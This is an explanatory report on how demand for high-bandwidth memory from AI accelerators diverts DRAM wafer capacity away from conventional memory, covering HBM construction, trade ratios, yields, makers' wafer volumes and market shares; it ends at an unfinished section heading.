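# How AI demand for high-bandwidth memory affects DRAM production and the supply of consumer graphics cards

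## What are DRAM, GDDR and HBM, and who makes them?

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the main working memory of computers, where a processor keeps the programs and data it is using. PCs, phones, servers and graphics cards all contain it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a kind of DRAM in which several chips are stacked and placed beside the processor. Most of it goes into AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, such as data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. Memory makers produce HBM on the same lines as the DRAM in home PCs and gaming cards. When AI companies order more HBM, the makers have to build new lines, which takes years, or make less of their other DRAM.

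### Cells, dies and wafers

A DRAM cell stores one bit in a capacitor, which holds a charge or doesn't (a 1 or a 0), and has a transistor that connects the capacitor to the wiring for reading and writing. The memory is called "dynamic" because the charge leaks away and every cell has to be rewritten at short intervals, typically every 64 milliseconds. The design's advantage is that it takes little silicon. Static RAM, the fast memory inside processors, needs no refreshing but usually takes six transistors per bit, which makes it far too expensive for main memory.

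Factories build these cells by the billion on wafers, thin discs of silicon 30 centimetres across, and then cut each wafer into dies, the small rectangles that become individual chips. Some dies turn out faulty; the share that works is the yield. Since one die may hold several times as much as another, the industry counts its output in bits and not in chips:

bit supply = wafers × dies per wafer × bits per die × yield

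Product capacities are listed in gigabytes, at eight bits to the byte, so a 24-gigabit die holds 3 GB. A maker can raise its bit supply by starting more wafers, moving to a finer process that fits more cells into the same area, or producing fewer defective dies. A product that needs more silicon per bit, or has a higher defect rate, lowers the bit supply even when every production line runs at full capacity.

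### The same cell in different packages

DDR5 is the current main memory of PCs and servers. It comes on plug-in modules, and analysts discussing server memory prices usually quote the price of the server module, called an RDIMM. LPDDR is a low-power type of DRAM used mainly in phones and thin laptops. GDDR, now in its GDDR7 generation, is the memory used in graphics cards, where separate chips are soldered to the board around the graphics processor. All of these types are usually called "conventional DRAM" to distinguish them from HBM.

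All types of DRAM, including HBM, store bits in the same kind of cell, and the same factories can make them. They differ in their packaging and in the circuits that move data on and off the die. Because of these differences, a maker can't switch a wafer to another product once production is under way, or sell a finished HBM die as DDR5.

An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies, ground very thin, on top of a base die. Vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias run through each die and join it to its neighbours. The base die holds no main memory and manages the traffic between the stack and the processor. Micron's *HBM3E product brief* gives dimensions of 11 by 11 millimetres and a height of 0.72 millimetres for a stack of eight or twelve memory dies, holding 24 or 36 GB. With twelve memory dies and a base die, each layer averages less than 0.06 millimetres, including the joints.

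HBM3E was the main generation on sale through the first half of 2026, and HBM4 is now replacing it. The HBM4 standard from JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, allows stacks of 4 to 16 dies holding up to 64 GB. The base die has also changed, and in the HBM4 that Samsung (2026) began shipping in February, it is made with a 4-nanometre logic process, the kind used for processors.

Thousands of separate wires connect the stack to the processor, and an ordinary circuit board can't carry that many across such a small gap. The stack and the processor therefore usually sit side by side on an interposer, a layer with very fine wiring, inside a single package. Unlike a DDR5 module in a PC, HBM can't be added to a finished product.

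### Working out the bandwidth

Bandwidth is the amount of data that a memory can deliver per second. It follows from two numbers, the width of the interface (how many data wires run in parallel) and the data rate of each wire:

bandwidth in GB/s = interface width in bits × data rate in Gbit/s ÷ 8

NVIDIA's largest consumer graphics card, the GeForce RTX 5090, has sixteen 32-bit memory controllers that work in parallel, according to HWCooling's *Blackwell*, an analysis of the card's chip. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* gives the memory's data rate as 28 Gbit/s. One GDDR7 chip therefore delivers 32 × 28 ÷ 8 = 112 GB/s, and the card's sixteen chips together deliver 1,792 GB/s, or about 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s).

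An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data wires. Micron's *High-bandwidth memory* gives a speed of more than 9.2 Gbit/s per wire, so the stack delivers about 1.2 TB/s. HBM4 doubles the number of wires to 2,048. At the 8 Gbit/s per wire in JEDEC's standard, an HBM4 stack delivers 2 TB/s, and products already run faster than that. Samsung specifies a steady speed of 11.7 Gbit/s per wire for its HBM4, which works out to 3.0 TB/s per stack. The 3.3 TB/s in the same announcement is the maximum, which requires 13 Gbit/s per wire.

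| Memory | Interface width | Data rate per wire | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GDDR7 chip (RTX 5090) | 32 bits | 28 Gbit/s | 112 GB/s |
| All 16 GDDR7 chips of an RTX 5090 | 512 bits | 28 Gbit/s | 1,792 GB/s |
| One HBM3E stack (Micron) | 1,024 bits | 9.2 Gbit/s | 1,178 GB/s |
| One HBM4 stack (JEDEC standard) | 2,048 bits | 8 Gbit/s | 2,048 GB/s |
| One HBM4 stack (Samsung) | 2,048 bits | 11.7 Gbit/s | 2,995 GB/s |

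A GDDR7 wire carries data about three times as fast as an HBM3E wire. HBM makes up for this by using many more wires, so a single HBM4 stack running at the standard speed has more bandwidth than all the memory on the fastest consumer card in the table. HBM's shorter, slower wires also use less energy per bit, which is important in a data centre.

### Why AI accelerators need so much of it

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, from memory into the processor. It then does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight.

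A rough calculation shows how much longer a processor can spend reading a model's weights than computing with them. NVIDIA lists its current accelerator, the Rubin GPU, with 288 GB of HBM4, a bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s and 17.5 million billion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Suppose it runs a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each for a single user. For each token (a word or part of a word), reading the 70 GB of weights takes about 3.6 milliseconds, and the 140 billion operations take about 8 millionths of a second. The arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double the speed of text generation, while doubling the processor's speed would not increase it.

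Companies that serve AI models group requests, so that each time the accelerator reads a weight, it can use that weight for many users. On the figures above, the calculations for a group of about 450 users would take as long as reading the weights. But grouping helps only with the weights, because each conversation also has its own store of intermediate results for all the text so far (the key-value cache). The accelerator has to read this cache again for every new token, and the cache grows as the conversation gets longer. Users can share it only where their texts begin with the same words. So bandwidth often limits text generation, though not always.

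Memory bandwidth matters much less while the model is reading the user's prompt. The accelerator can process thousands of prompt tokens together, reading the weights once for all of them, so arithmetic tends to be the bottleneck. NVIDIA designed the Rubin CPX around this difference. WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU* describes it as a chip with 128 GB of the cheaper GDDR7 for the prompt phase, while GPUs with HBM4 would generate the tokens. NVIDIA's current list of Vera Rubin racks doesn't include the CPX, so it is better evidence of how engineers see the problem than of what customers are buying.

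Matching the 19.2 TB/s memory bandwidth of one Rubin GPU with GDDR7 would take 172 chips at the speed of those in the RTX 5090, all soldered close to one processor. Rubin reaches that bandwidth with eight 36 GB HBM4 stacks inside the package. Accelerator makers therefore accept HBM's drawbacks, including its need for roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5. Makers of consumer cards have had less reason to accept them, although AMD sold graphics cards with HBM from 2015.

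AI servers also use conventional DRAM. A full Vera Rubin rack has 72 GPUs with a total of 20.7 TB of HBM4, and its 36 central processors can carry up to 54 TB of LPDDR5X, the type of memory found in phones. By capacity, the rack may therefore contain more than twice as much conventional DRAM as HBM. AI demand can tighten the supply of conventional DRAM both directly and by diverting wafers to HBM.

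### The makers

Three companies dominate DRAM: Samsung Electronics and SK hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A fourth, China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is growing fast. The table uses figures from the market researcher Counterpoint. The shares for the third quarter of 2026 come from a report on the Korean news site iNews24, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026), and the others come from *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (Counterpoint Research, 2026).

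| Maker | DRAM, Q3 2025 | DRAM, Q3 2026 | HBM, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 38% | 33% |
| SK hynix | 33% | 29% | 50% |
| Micron | 26% | 21% | 18% |
| CXMT | 5% | 9% | not listed |

TrendForce, another market researcher, reports nearly the same shares for the third quarter of 2026. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) lists them as 37.8% for Samsung, 28.7% for SK hynix and 20.6% for Micron, which add up to 87% of total DRAM revenue of more than $192.6 billion. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, still puts the three companies' share of DRAM production at more than 90%. Their share of revenue was that high a year earlier, before CXMT nearly doubled its own.

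Fewer companies make HBM, and Counterpoint's HBM table lists only the big three. SK hynix still leads, but its share fell from 64% in the second quarter of 2025 to 50% a year later, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%. Counterpoint's research director, Hwang Min-sung, expects Samsung to take first place in 2027 because of its HBM4. Small Taiwanese firms such as Nanya and Winbond use older processes and sell the DDR3 and DDR4 that the large makers are moving away from. Nanya's revenue rose by 59.9% in a single quarter.

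These are shares of revenue, which can change a lot without any change in the factories. Bits and wafers are better measures of how much memory is made. TrendForce's figure for SK hynix fell from 28.8% in the first quarter of 2026 to 24.9% in the second, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), then rose to 28.7% in the third. TrendForce attributed the recovery to sharp price rises on SK hynix's products for cloud companies. Across the whole market, Counterpoint estimated that third-quarter DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while 박 reports that bit shipments grew by only about 4%.

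### Contract and spot prices

Most DRAM is sold at contract prices, which the makers negotiate with large buyers such as PC makers, phone makers and cloud companies, usually for a quarter at a time. Negotiations can continue well into the quarter. When TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) appeared on 29 October, suppliers and cloud companies had still not settled server memory prices for the quarter that began on 1 October. TrendForce had by then raised its forecast for the increase in conventional DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%.

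The spot price is what a buyer pays for a small lot for immediate delivery. The buyers are traders and smaller firms, including some that assemble memory modules for shops. Spot prices change daily and are the first to react when supply tightens, but they apply to a small share of the market and tend to overshoot. A doubling of the spot price can cause trouble for a small module assembler, but it is a poor guide to what a large PC maker is paying that month.

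Some buyers now sign long-term agreements, which fix volumes and sometimes prices for more than a year. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reports that these agreements are becoming more common among large buyers, who depend less on the spot market as a result. TrendForce reports that price ceilings in such agreements now cover nearly half of the volume that customers buy. Buyers and suppliers still bargain every quarter, however. North American cloud companies ordered more RDIMMs after signing their agreements, and those extra orders were the main reason that contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026. Further increases probably fall hardest on buyers without a price ceiling.

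## Why does HBM use about three times as much wafer per gigabyte as DDR5?

A wafer made into HBM yields about a third as much memory as one made into DDR5. The industry measures this difference with the trade ratio, the number of bits of DDR5 that a maker could produce from the wafer area needed for one bit of HBM. At three to one, the 288 GB of HBM4 on a single Rubin GPU uses as much wafer area as 864 GB of DDR5, enough for 27 PCs with 32 GB each.

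### Where the figure comes from

The figure of three goes back to Micron's calls with investors. In September 2023, Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) listed the causes without giving a ratio. An HBM3E die was roughly twice the size of a DDR5 die of the same capacity, and HBM also needed an interface die, or base die, and a complex stack that lowered yield. In December, Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) put HBM's total wafer use per gigabyte at "more than two times" that of DDR5.

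Micron raised the figure to "approximately three times" in March 2024, in its *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024). Sanjay Mehrotra, the chief executive, said the ratio applied to HBM3E across the industry when HBM3E and DDR5 are made on the same node, or process generation. He did not explain the increase since December. Micron had started volume production of HBM3E that quarter, so the higher figure may reflect results from its own production lines.

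Micron has stood by the figure since. Otto (2026), in *Micron*, reports that Manish Bhatia, the company's head of global operations, said in May 2026 that HBM needs more than three times the wafer capacity per bit. In August, Micron's HBM specialist Raghu Sreeramaneni spoke at Hot Chips, an annual chip design conference. According to ServeTheHome's live report of the talk, *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), HBM3E takes about three times as much silicon as DDR5 for the same capacity. TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* (2026) uses the same factor.

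Micron benefits from DRAM scarcity, so it isn't a neutral source for this ratio, which it has used to tell investors that DRAM of every kind will stay scarce. But the causes it lists are real and can be roughly quantified.

### A larger die for the same capacity

Two things determine the ratio, the area of silicon per bit and the share of that silicon that ends up in a working product:

trade ratio = (HBM area per bit ÷ DDR5 area per bit) × (DDR5 yield ÷ HBM yield)

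By Micron's figures, the first factor is about two, because an HBM die has much more circuitry around its cells than a DDR5 die. The cells themselves take up about the same area in both products when made on the same node.

Much of that circuitry serves the wide interface. A DDR5 die usually has 4 to 16 data pins, while an HBM3E stack has 1,024 data wires. To keep that many wires busy, the dies have to read from many places at once, so designers divide each die into more banks, which are blocks of cells that can work on separate requests. A DDR5 die has 32 banks, and ServeTheHome gives 128 for an HBM3E die and 256 for HBM4. Each bank needs its own circuits to select a row and sense the tiny charges in it, and data paths have to run from all the banks to the vertical connections.

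The vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, take up room too, because designers can't put memory cells in them or right beside them. Signals from the top die and the current that powers the upper dies pass through every die below, so each die needs room for the other dies' connections as well as its own. Micron put twice as many vias into HBM3E as were in the HBM3 products then on sale.

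Error correction adds a little more. Since HBM3, according to ServeTheHome, each access to 256 bits of data has come with 16 additional bits that the system can use for detecting and repairing errors. That is 6% more cells, none of which count towards the capacity on the label. (Server modules with DDR5 store such bits on additional chips.)

Each HBM stack also has a base die, which adds silicon but no capacity. One base die under twelve memory dies of about the same size increases the total area by about 8%. The base die doesn't always take capacity from DRAM production. Micron makes its HBM4 base dies in-house, but Samsung makes its own on logic lines, where they compete for capacity with processors rather than DDR5. Wang (2026), in *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4*, reports that an estimated 50–60% of Samsung's 4-nanometre capacity went to HBM4 base dies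 in August 2026.

At Hot Chips, Sreeramaneni used the example of a package with two GPUs and eight twelve-layer HBM4 stacks. TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026) reports that memory makes up about 90% of the package's silicon, and ServeTheHome gives the total silicon area as over 12,000 square millimetres. The memory in one such package would therefore take up about 15% of a 30-centimetre wafer, even if every die on the wafer worked.

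### Losses in thinning and stacking

An HBM die with twice the area of a DDR5 die of the same capacity uses twice as much wafer per gigabyte. Making the base die on the same lines raises that ratio to about 2.2. For the ratio to reach three, HBM's yield from the wafer to the finished stack would have to be about 72% of DDR5's.

Some of the loss occurs before stacking begins, because defects are scattered over the wafer and a die with twice the area is roughly twice as likely to contain one. Makers can save many dies by replacing faulty cells with spare ones, but they also do this for DDR5.

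The next steps have no equivalent in an ordinary DDR5 module. The maker grinds the wafer down from the back, cuts out dies thinner than a sheet of paper, and stacks and bonds them so that thousands of connections line up at every layer. Thin silicon warps and cracks easily. The materials in the finished device also expand by different amounts as they warm up, which strains the joints.

When a DDR5 die fails, the maker loses that die. When one layer of an HBM stack fails after bonding, the maker usually loses the whole stack, including the good dies in it. If every layer has the same chance of success, and a fault in one layer has no connection with faults in the others, then

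stack yield = (success rate per layer)^(number of layers)

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 96% | 72% | 61% | 52% |

A 99% success rate per layer means throwing away about one in nine twelve-layer stacks and more than one in seven sixteen-layer stacks. The formula somewhat overstates the losses where faults cluster, for example when a badly adjusted machine damages several layers of the same stack. But the success rate per layer is unlikely to stay the same as stacks get taller. Fireside Alpha (2026), in *Hot Chips '26*, describes HBM as confined to a fixed height, so additional layers have to be thinner or closer together, and thinner dies are harder to handle.

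Heat makes tall stacks harder still. The bottom of the stack produces the most heat, but the cooling is at the top, so the heat has to travel through all the layers. Micron is working on fusion bonding, which joins the dies with less insulating material between them, so more heat gets through. Saving wafers isn't its main purpose, and any new bonding method can save wafers only once it has a high success rate.

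### Extra testing

Because one bad die can ruin eleven good ones in a stack, makers test the dies on the wafer before stacking them, then test the completed stack. Some faults appear only at full speed or after bonding, so Micron's HBM3E includes circuits that test the memory at its rated speed with realistic traffic.

Testing affects the trade ratio through the dies and stacks it rejects, since the tests themselves use hardly any wafer area. The standard for HBM has to be strict. The package in Sreeramaneni's example contains 96 memory dies, and a single unreliable one means that "the entire SIP has a problem", as Fireside Alpha quotes the talk (the SIP is the whole package, including its processors). If each die had a 99.9% chance of lasting for a given period, only 91% of such packages would get through it without a failure. According to Meta data cited by Micron, HBM faults caused roughly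 17% of the unplanned interruptions during Llama 3 training.

### What is known about HBM4 yields

Makers rarely publish their yields, so most of the numbers come from the press. 第一财经's *三星电子HBM4近期良率据悉已达80%* (2026) puts the yield of Samsung's HBM4 at 80%, up from less than 60% in February, when mass production began. The industry had expected Samsung to reach that level around the end of the year. 강 (2026), in *삼성 HBM4 수율 80%···'기술 추격'서 '물량 공세'로*, also gives 80%, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80%*, gives "close to 80%". All three articles appeared within about two and a half hours on 10 August 2026, so they probably go back to a single report and shouldn't count as three confirmations.

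If the numbers are right, Samsung now gets about a third more HBM4 from the same number of wafers than it did in February. Assuming all the losses occurred in stacking, an increase in the success rate per layer from about 95.8% to 98.2% would explain the whole improvement for a twelve-layer stack.

It isn't clear, though, which losses the 80% includes. A DRAM maker can quote the share of good dies on a wafer or the share of good stacks at the end of assembly. Samsung makes the memory dies for its HBM4 on its 1c process. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 1c DRAM Yields Reportedly Reach up to 70%* (2025) put that process's yield at 50–70% in tests in June 2025, up from less than 30% the year before. By October, DIGITIMES's *Samsung's HBM4 business shows promise as 1c DRAM yield nears 80%* put it at nearly 80%. These are die yields. If 80% of the dies passed and 80% of the stacks built from them worked,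 only 64% of the silicon would end up in stacks that Samsung could sell. The 64% illustrates why it matters which yield is quoted, rather than serving as an estimate, because the die yield has probably improved since October.

The next version, HBM4E, is at an earlier stage. *Samsung pushes HBM lead as HBM4E yield tops 70%* (Financial News, 2026) reports that Jae-hyuk Song, Samsung's chip technology chief, told staff in June that more than 70% had passed reliability tests. It adds that the industry generally considers a process mature at 80%. Micron has published no percentage for HBM4, but Bhatia said in May that its yield was improving faster than expected.

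### Checking the ratio against TrendForce's estimates

Comparing HBM's share of wafers with its share of bits gives another estimate of the trade ratio. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (June 2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, HBM took 18% of DRAM wafer input but supplied only 8% of the bits. Out of every 100 wafers, 18 produced 8% of the bits, or 0.44% per wafer, while the other 82 produced 92%, or 1.12% per wafer. A wafer of conventional DRAM therefore yielded about 2.5 times as many bits as a wafer of HBM.

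In general, if w is HBM's share of wafer input and b its share of bit supply,

implied ratio = (w ÷ b) ÷ ((1 − w) ÷ (1 − b))

| End of year | HBM share of wafer input | HBM share of bit supply | Implied ratio | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 | 2.3–2.8 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 22% | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6–3.1 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 | 2.7–3.1 |

The results are slightly below Micron's figure of three, but close enough to make it believable. The apparent rise from 2.5 to 2.9 may not be real, because TrendForce rounds its shares to whole percentages. With a share as small as 8%, rounding affects the ratio enough that the possible ranges for 2025 and 2026 overlap.

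The wafer shares also describe the end of each year, while the bits seem to be those supplied over a period, made from wafers that entered production months earlier. While HBM's share is growing, the year-end wafer share is too high for those bits, which inflates the ratio. Averaging the wafer shares at the start and end of the year gives a ratio of about 2.5 for 2026 and 2.4 for 2027.

TrendForce's wafer estimate refers to HBM "among the top three suppliers", while the bit share appears to cover all DRAM. If the wafer total leaves out CXMT and the small Taiwanese makers, HBM's share of all wafers is below 18%, and the true ratio is lower than the one calculated from these figures.

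Even with perfect data, the calculation would give a slightly lower ratio than Micron's. Micron compares HBM with DDR5 on the same node, whereas the calculation uses TrendForce's totals for all conventional DRAM, including DDR4 and other products from older processes that fit fewer bits on a wafer.

The ratio also depends on which process each maker uses. Samsung builds HBM4 on its newest process, but Micron and SK hynix use older ones. Micron uses its 1-beta node, and its *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gives the successor, 1-gamma, a 30% higher bit density. If Micron kept a line on 1-beta for HBM4 instead of converting it to 1-gamma for DDR5, it would give up 3.9 bits of DDR5 for each bit of HBM4, assuming a same-node ratio of three.

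TrendForce's shares are also estimates, not counts of wafers and chips. Its analysts estimate die sizes and yields to compare the revenue from a wafer of HBM with that from a wafer of DDR5, and they may well have used similar assumptions to convert wafers to bits. If so, the table shows that TrendForce and Micron agree, which is weaker support than an independent measurement. A ratio between 2.4 and 3 fits the public information, and three is a reasonable round number for HBM3E and DDR5 on the same node.

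### Will HBM4 and HBM4E raise the ratio?

Micron expects the ratio to rise with newer generations of HBM. In March 2024, it predicted a higher ratio for HBM4 than for HBM3E because of HBM4's greater performance and more complex packaging, and Bhatia said in May 2026 that the ratio was increasing with each generation. According to *Q2-25 FY24 Earnings Release and Analyst Call*, a forum post about Micron's March 2025 call, the company expected a ratio of more than four to one for HBM4E. Micron seems to have been more cautious at Hot Chips. *Micron Reveals HBM Requires Three Times More Wafer Area Than DDR5* (Daily News, 2026), an anonymous summary of the talk, reports that a Micron representative said only that the ratio would not improve with HBM4.

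The design of HBM4 also suggests a higher trade ratio, meaning more wafer per gigabyte relative to DDR5. HBM4 has twice as many banks per die as HBM3E and twice as many data wires, and both take up area that could have held memory cells. TrendForce expects larger dies in 2027. This may already be affecting Micron's costs. Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* reports that management named a higher trade ratio as one of two reasons why its DRAM would cost more per bit in the near term.

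Some changes reduce the number of wafers that memory makers need per gigabyte of HBM. Yields improve as a product matures, as they apparently have at Samsung. Memory makers are also moving base dies off their own lines. TrendForce's *Micron More Upbeat on Outlook* (2026) reports that Micron will use the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC for the base dies of HBM4E. Micron plans to make the HBM4E memory dies on 1-gamma, which will give it more HBM bits per wafer than 1-beta. Micron's HBM will then no longer be a node behind its DDR5, but the ratio between the two on the same node won't change, because DDR5 benefits just as much from 1-gamma.

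HBM4E could use four times as much wafer per gigabyte as DDR5, but that ratio looks high for HBM as a whole in 2027. At that ratio, HBM would supply under 10% of DRAM bits from 30% of the wafers, but TrendForce forecasts 13%. HBM4E only enters volume production that year, and most HBM sold will be HBM4. A ratio of four would also require very large dies or poor yields. If HBM4E reached 80% of DDR5's yield, its dies would have to be about 3.2 times the size of DDR5 dies of the same capacity, compared with roughly twice for HBM3E.

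## How much DRAM production has moved to HBM?

By late 2026, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together had capacity for about 400,000 to 500,000 HBM wafers a month, up from perhaps 110,000 in 2023. TrendForce forecast that HBM would make up 22% of their DRAM wafer input at the end of 2026.

DRAM makers don't regularly publish how many wafers they put into HBM production. The available figures are estimates by market researchers or by newspapers citing unnamed industry sources. The companies' own statements mostly confirm that production is moving to HBM, but not how much. SK hynix (2026), in *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1*, the prospectus for its US share sale, names an "industry-wide reallocation of production capacity to HBM" among the causes of the rise in conventional DRAM prices. This carries more weight than a remark at a trade show because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus.

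### Wafer volumes by company

TrendForce forecast that by the end of 2024 Samsung would be able to produce 130,000 HBM wafers a month, SK hynix 120,000 to 125,000 and Micron about 20,000, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production*. SK hynix was doubling its Cheongju production lines for vertical connections (TSVs) that year, and Samsung aimed for 2.5 times its 2023 volume. If both targets translated directly into wafers, SK hynix would have started from about 60,000 a month and Samsung from about 50,000. Micron had skipped HBM3 and had little experience with vertical connections.

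A year later, Samsung had reached 170,000 wafers and SK hynix 160,000 to 170,000. These figures come from the Korean newspaper ETNews, as cited in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 50% HBM Capacity Surge in 2026, Spotlight on HBM4* (2025). They are not TrendForce's own estimates, because its news service summarises press reports and works independently of its analysts.

The estimates for late 2026 also originated with ETNews. TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026) gives 150,000 to 200,000 wafers a month each for Samsung and SK hynix. Unnamed sources in 권 (2026), *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다*, expected Micron to add up to 60,000 wafers a month during the year, for a total of about 100,000.

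| Maker | End of 2024 (forecast) | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 130,000 | 170,000 | 150,000–200,000 |
| SK hynix | 120,000–125,000 | 160,000–170,000 | 150,000–200,000 |
| Micron | 20,000 | 40,000–50,000 | about 100,000 |
| Total | 270,000–275,000 | 370,000–390,000 | 400,000–500,000 |

Micron's growth is the steepest, and its public statements are consistent with the press estimate but don't confirm it. In *美光HBM产能年底前有望翻倍，追赶三星、SK海力士步伐*, 张 reports that Micron's chief executive said in June 2026 that output of twelve-layer HBM4 was growing about twice as fast as output of twelve-layer HBM3E had. By then, Micron had earned more than $1 billion from HBM4. It packages HBM in Taiwan and Singapore, and was still moving equipment into both places in September, according to 권.

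### Samsung's missed target

At the end of 2025, ETNews reported that Samsung planned to increase its HBM production by 47% within a year, to 250,000 wafers a month. In February, SamMobile (2026) relayed a rumour that Samsung would raise production of HBM4 alone to 120,000 wafers a month.

Later reports suggest that neither happened. In September 2026, the Korean daily Chosun reported that Samsung was using about 150,000 wafers a month for HBM, with 75,000 of them for HBM4 and the rest for twelve-layer HBM3E. Samsung had stopped making eight-layer HBM3E and moved that capacity to HBM4, according to Newsquawk's *Samsung Electronics (005930 KS) has allocated half of its HBM production capacity*. Some of the growth in HBM4 therefore replaced older HBM rather than DDR5.

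TrendForce's analysts gave newer figures in Seoul on 18 November (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). They put Samsung's capacity for vertical connections at 180,000 wafers a month, rising to 280,000 by the end of 2027, and SK hynix's at 200,000, rising to 260,000. Most of Samsung's expansion seems to have slipped by about a year. One likely reason is that, by TrendForce's estimate, a wafer of server DDR5 has earned more than a wafer of HBM since early 2026, so Samsung had less to gain from hurrying.

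Samsung's head of memory development, Sangjun Hwang, however, said in March that the company would more than triple HBM production in 2026, with HBM4 accounting for over half of the increase, according to Asia Business Daily's *Applying 4nm Process to HBM4, Wafer Evaluation Underway*. Production can triple on nearly the same capacity only if much of that capacity was previously idle or produced few usable stacks. Suppose Samsung averages 150,000 wafers a month in 2026 and gets a third more HBM from each wafer than in 2025. Tripling production would then mean it used only about 67,000 wafers a month in 2025, when it had capacity for 170,000.

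That is plausible, since ETNews noted at the time that Samsung's output lagged behind its capacity because it had trouble meeting NVIDIA's demand. The capacity figures in the table therefore probably overstate how much DRAM production Samsung had given up in 2025, though they are likely to be closer to actual use for 2026.

### Checking the sum

The estimates for late 2026 add up to 400,000 to 500,000 HBM wafers a month. Dividing by HBM's share of wafer input gives the total number of DRAM wafers that they imply:

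total DRAM wafers = HBM wafers ÷ HBM's share of wafer input

A 22% share implies a total of 1.8 to 2.3 million a month, or 2.2 million using the November figures for Samsung and SK hynix and 100,000 for Micron. The 2025 estimates and TrendForce's 18% for the end of that year imply 2.1 to 2.2 million, so the figures for the two years are at least consistent with each other.

*DRAM-Ausbaupläne im Detail*, an article by Rißka on the German site ComputerBase, gives a total of about 2 million wafers a month at the end of 2026 for Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and CXMT, based on figures compiled by an analyst at the research firm Citrini. If TrendForce's 22% refers to the whole industry, about 440,000 of those wafers would be for HBM, which is in the middle of the press estimates.

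If the 22% refers only to the three big makers, press estimates of 400,000 to 500,000 wafers for HBM would be somewhat high. Rißka writes that CXMT has almost caught up with Micron, the smallest of the three, so CXMT can have at most a quarter of the 2 million wafers. The big three would then have between 1.5 and 2 million, and HBM between 330,000 and 440,000.

One reason to expect a gap of that size is that the press mostly reports capacity, while TrendForce's share refers to wafers that enter production. Another is that Rißka's total is a theoretical maximum and covers only the more recent processes, so the real number of DRAM wafers could be higher or lower than 2 million. None of this suggests that HBM's share is far from 22%. TrendForce published that forecast in June, and Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*, which lists facts published up to 22 November, still uses it.

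### What it takes to convert a line

DRAM makers can usually switch production from DDR5 to HBM without moving any machines. A DRAM factory builds transistors, capacitors and wiring on a wafer in hundreds of steps, such as printing patterns with light, etching material away and depositing new layers. DDR5 and HBM dies made on the same process go through nearly all of these steps on the same machines. To start making HBM dies, the maker loads a different set of masks, the templates for the patterns.

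HBM also needs equipment that ordinary DDR5 doesn't. Some machines etch deep, narrow holes into the silicon, and others fill them with metal to form the vertical connections. Thinning, bonding and stack testing also need their own machines. SK hynix bonds its stacks with MR-MUF, a method that injects a liquid between the stacked dies and hardens it to protect the circuits. The alternative, placing a film between the layers, carries heat away less efficiently.

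A maker's HBM output is limited by its supply of DRAM wafers or its equipment for connecting and stacking the dies, whichever is scarcer. Analysts often use "HBM capacity" to mean the capacity for making vertical connections through the dies, which is an upper limit on HBM output. When stacking equipment is idle, the DRAM lines can still make DDR5.

A maker with spare stacking equipment can convert production to HBM by changing its production plan and waiting the several months that a wafer needs to become a tested stack. Conversion takes longer if the maker must first add equipment to an existing building. 권 (2026), in *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다*, reports that SK hynix was discussing orders for bonding, cutting and inspection machines in November 2026 and wanted to install them in the first half of 2027. The likely site is P&T6 in Cheongju, a former chip factory that SK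 hynix chose for HBM in 2025 and has been fitting out since early 2026. At full use, the plant could handle more than 20,000 additional HBM wafers a month.

But P&T6 would only process DRAM wafers into HBM, not make them. SK hynix can take the wafers from lines that now make conventional DRAM, or from M15X, its new factory in the same city. M15X opened its cleanroom in October 2025 and received its first wafers in the first quarter of 2026, according to the prospectus. The press put its initial volume at about 10,000 wafers a month for HBM4.

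Some of HBM's growth comes from new factories, such as SK hynix's M15X, which don't reduce existing DDR5 production the way converting a DDR5 line to HBM does. PC memory buyers would still have been better off if SK hynix had used M15X for DDR5.

Conversions that involve a newer manufacturing process are the slowest, because the maker has to replace machines and then raise the yield. Samsung's plan for 2026 combined converted lines with an expansion of its P4 plant in Pyeongtaek. The company allowed about a year for this, but apparently either that was too little time or its priorities changed.

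### Can production move back?

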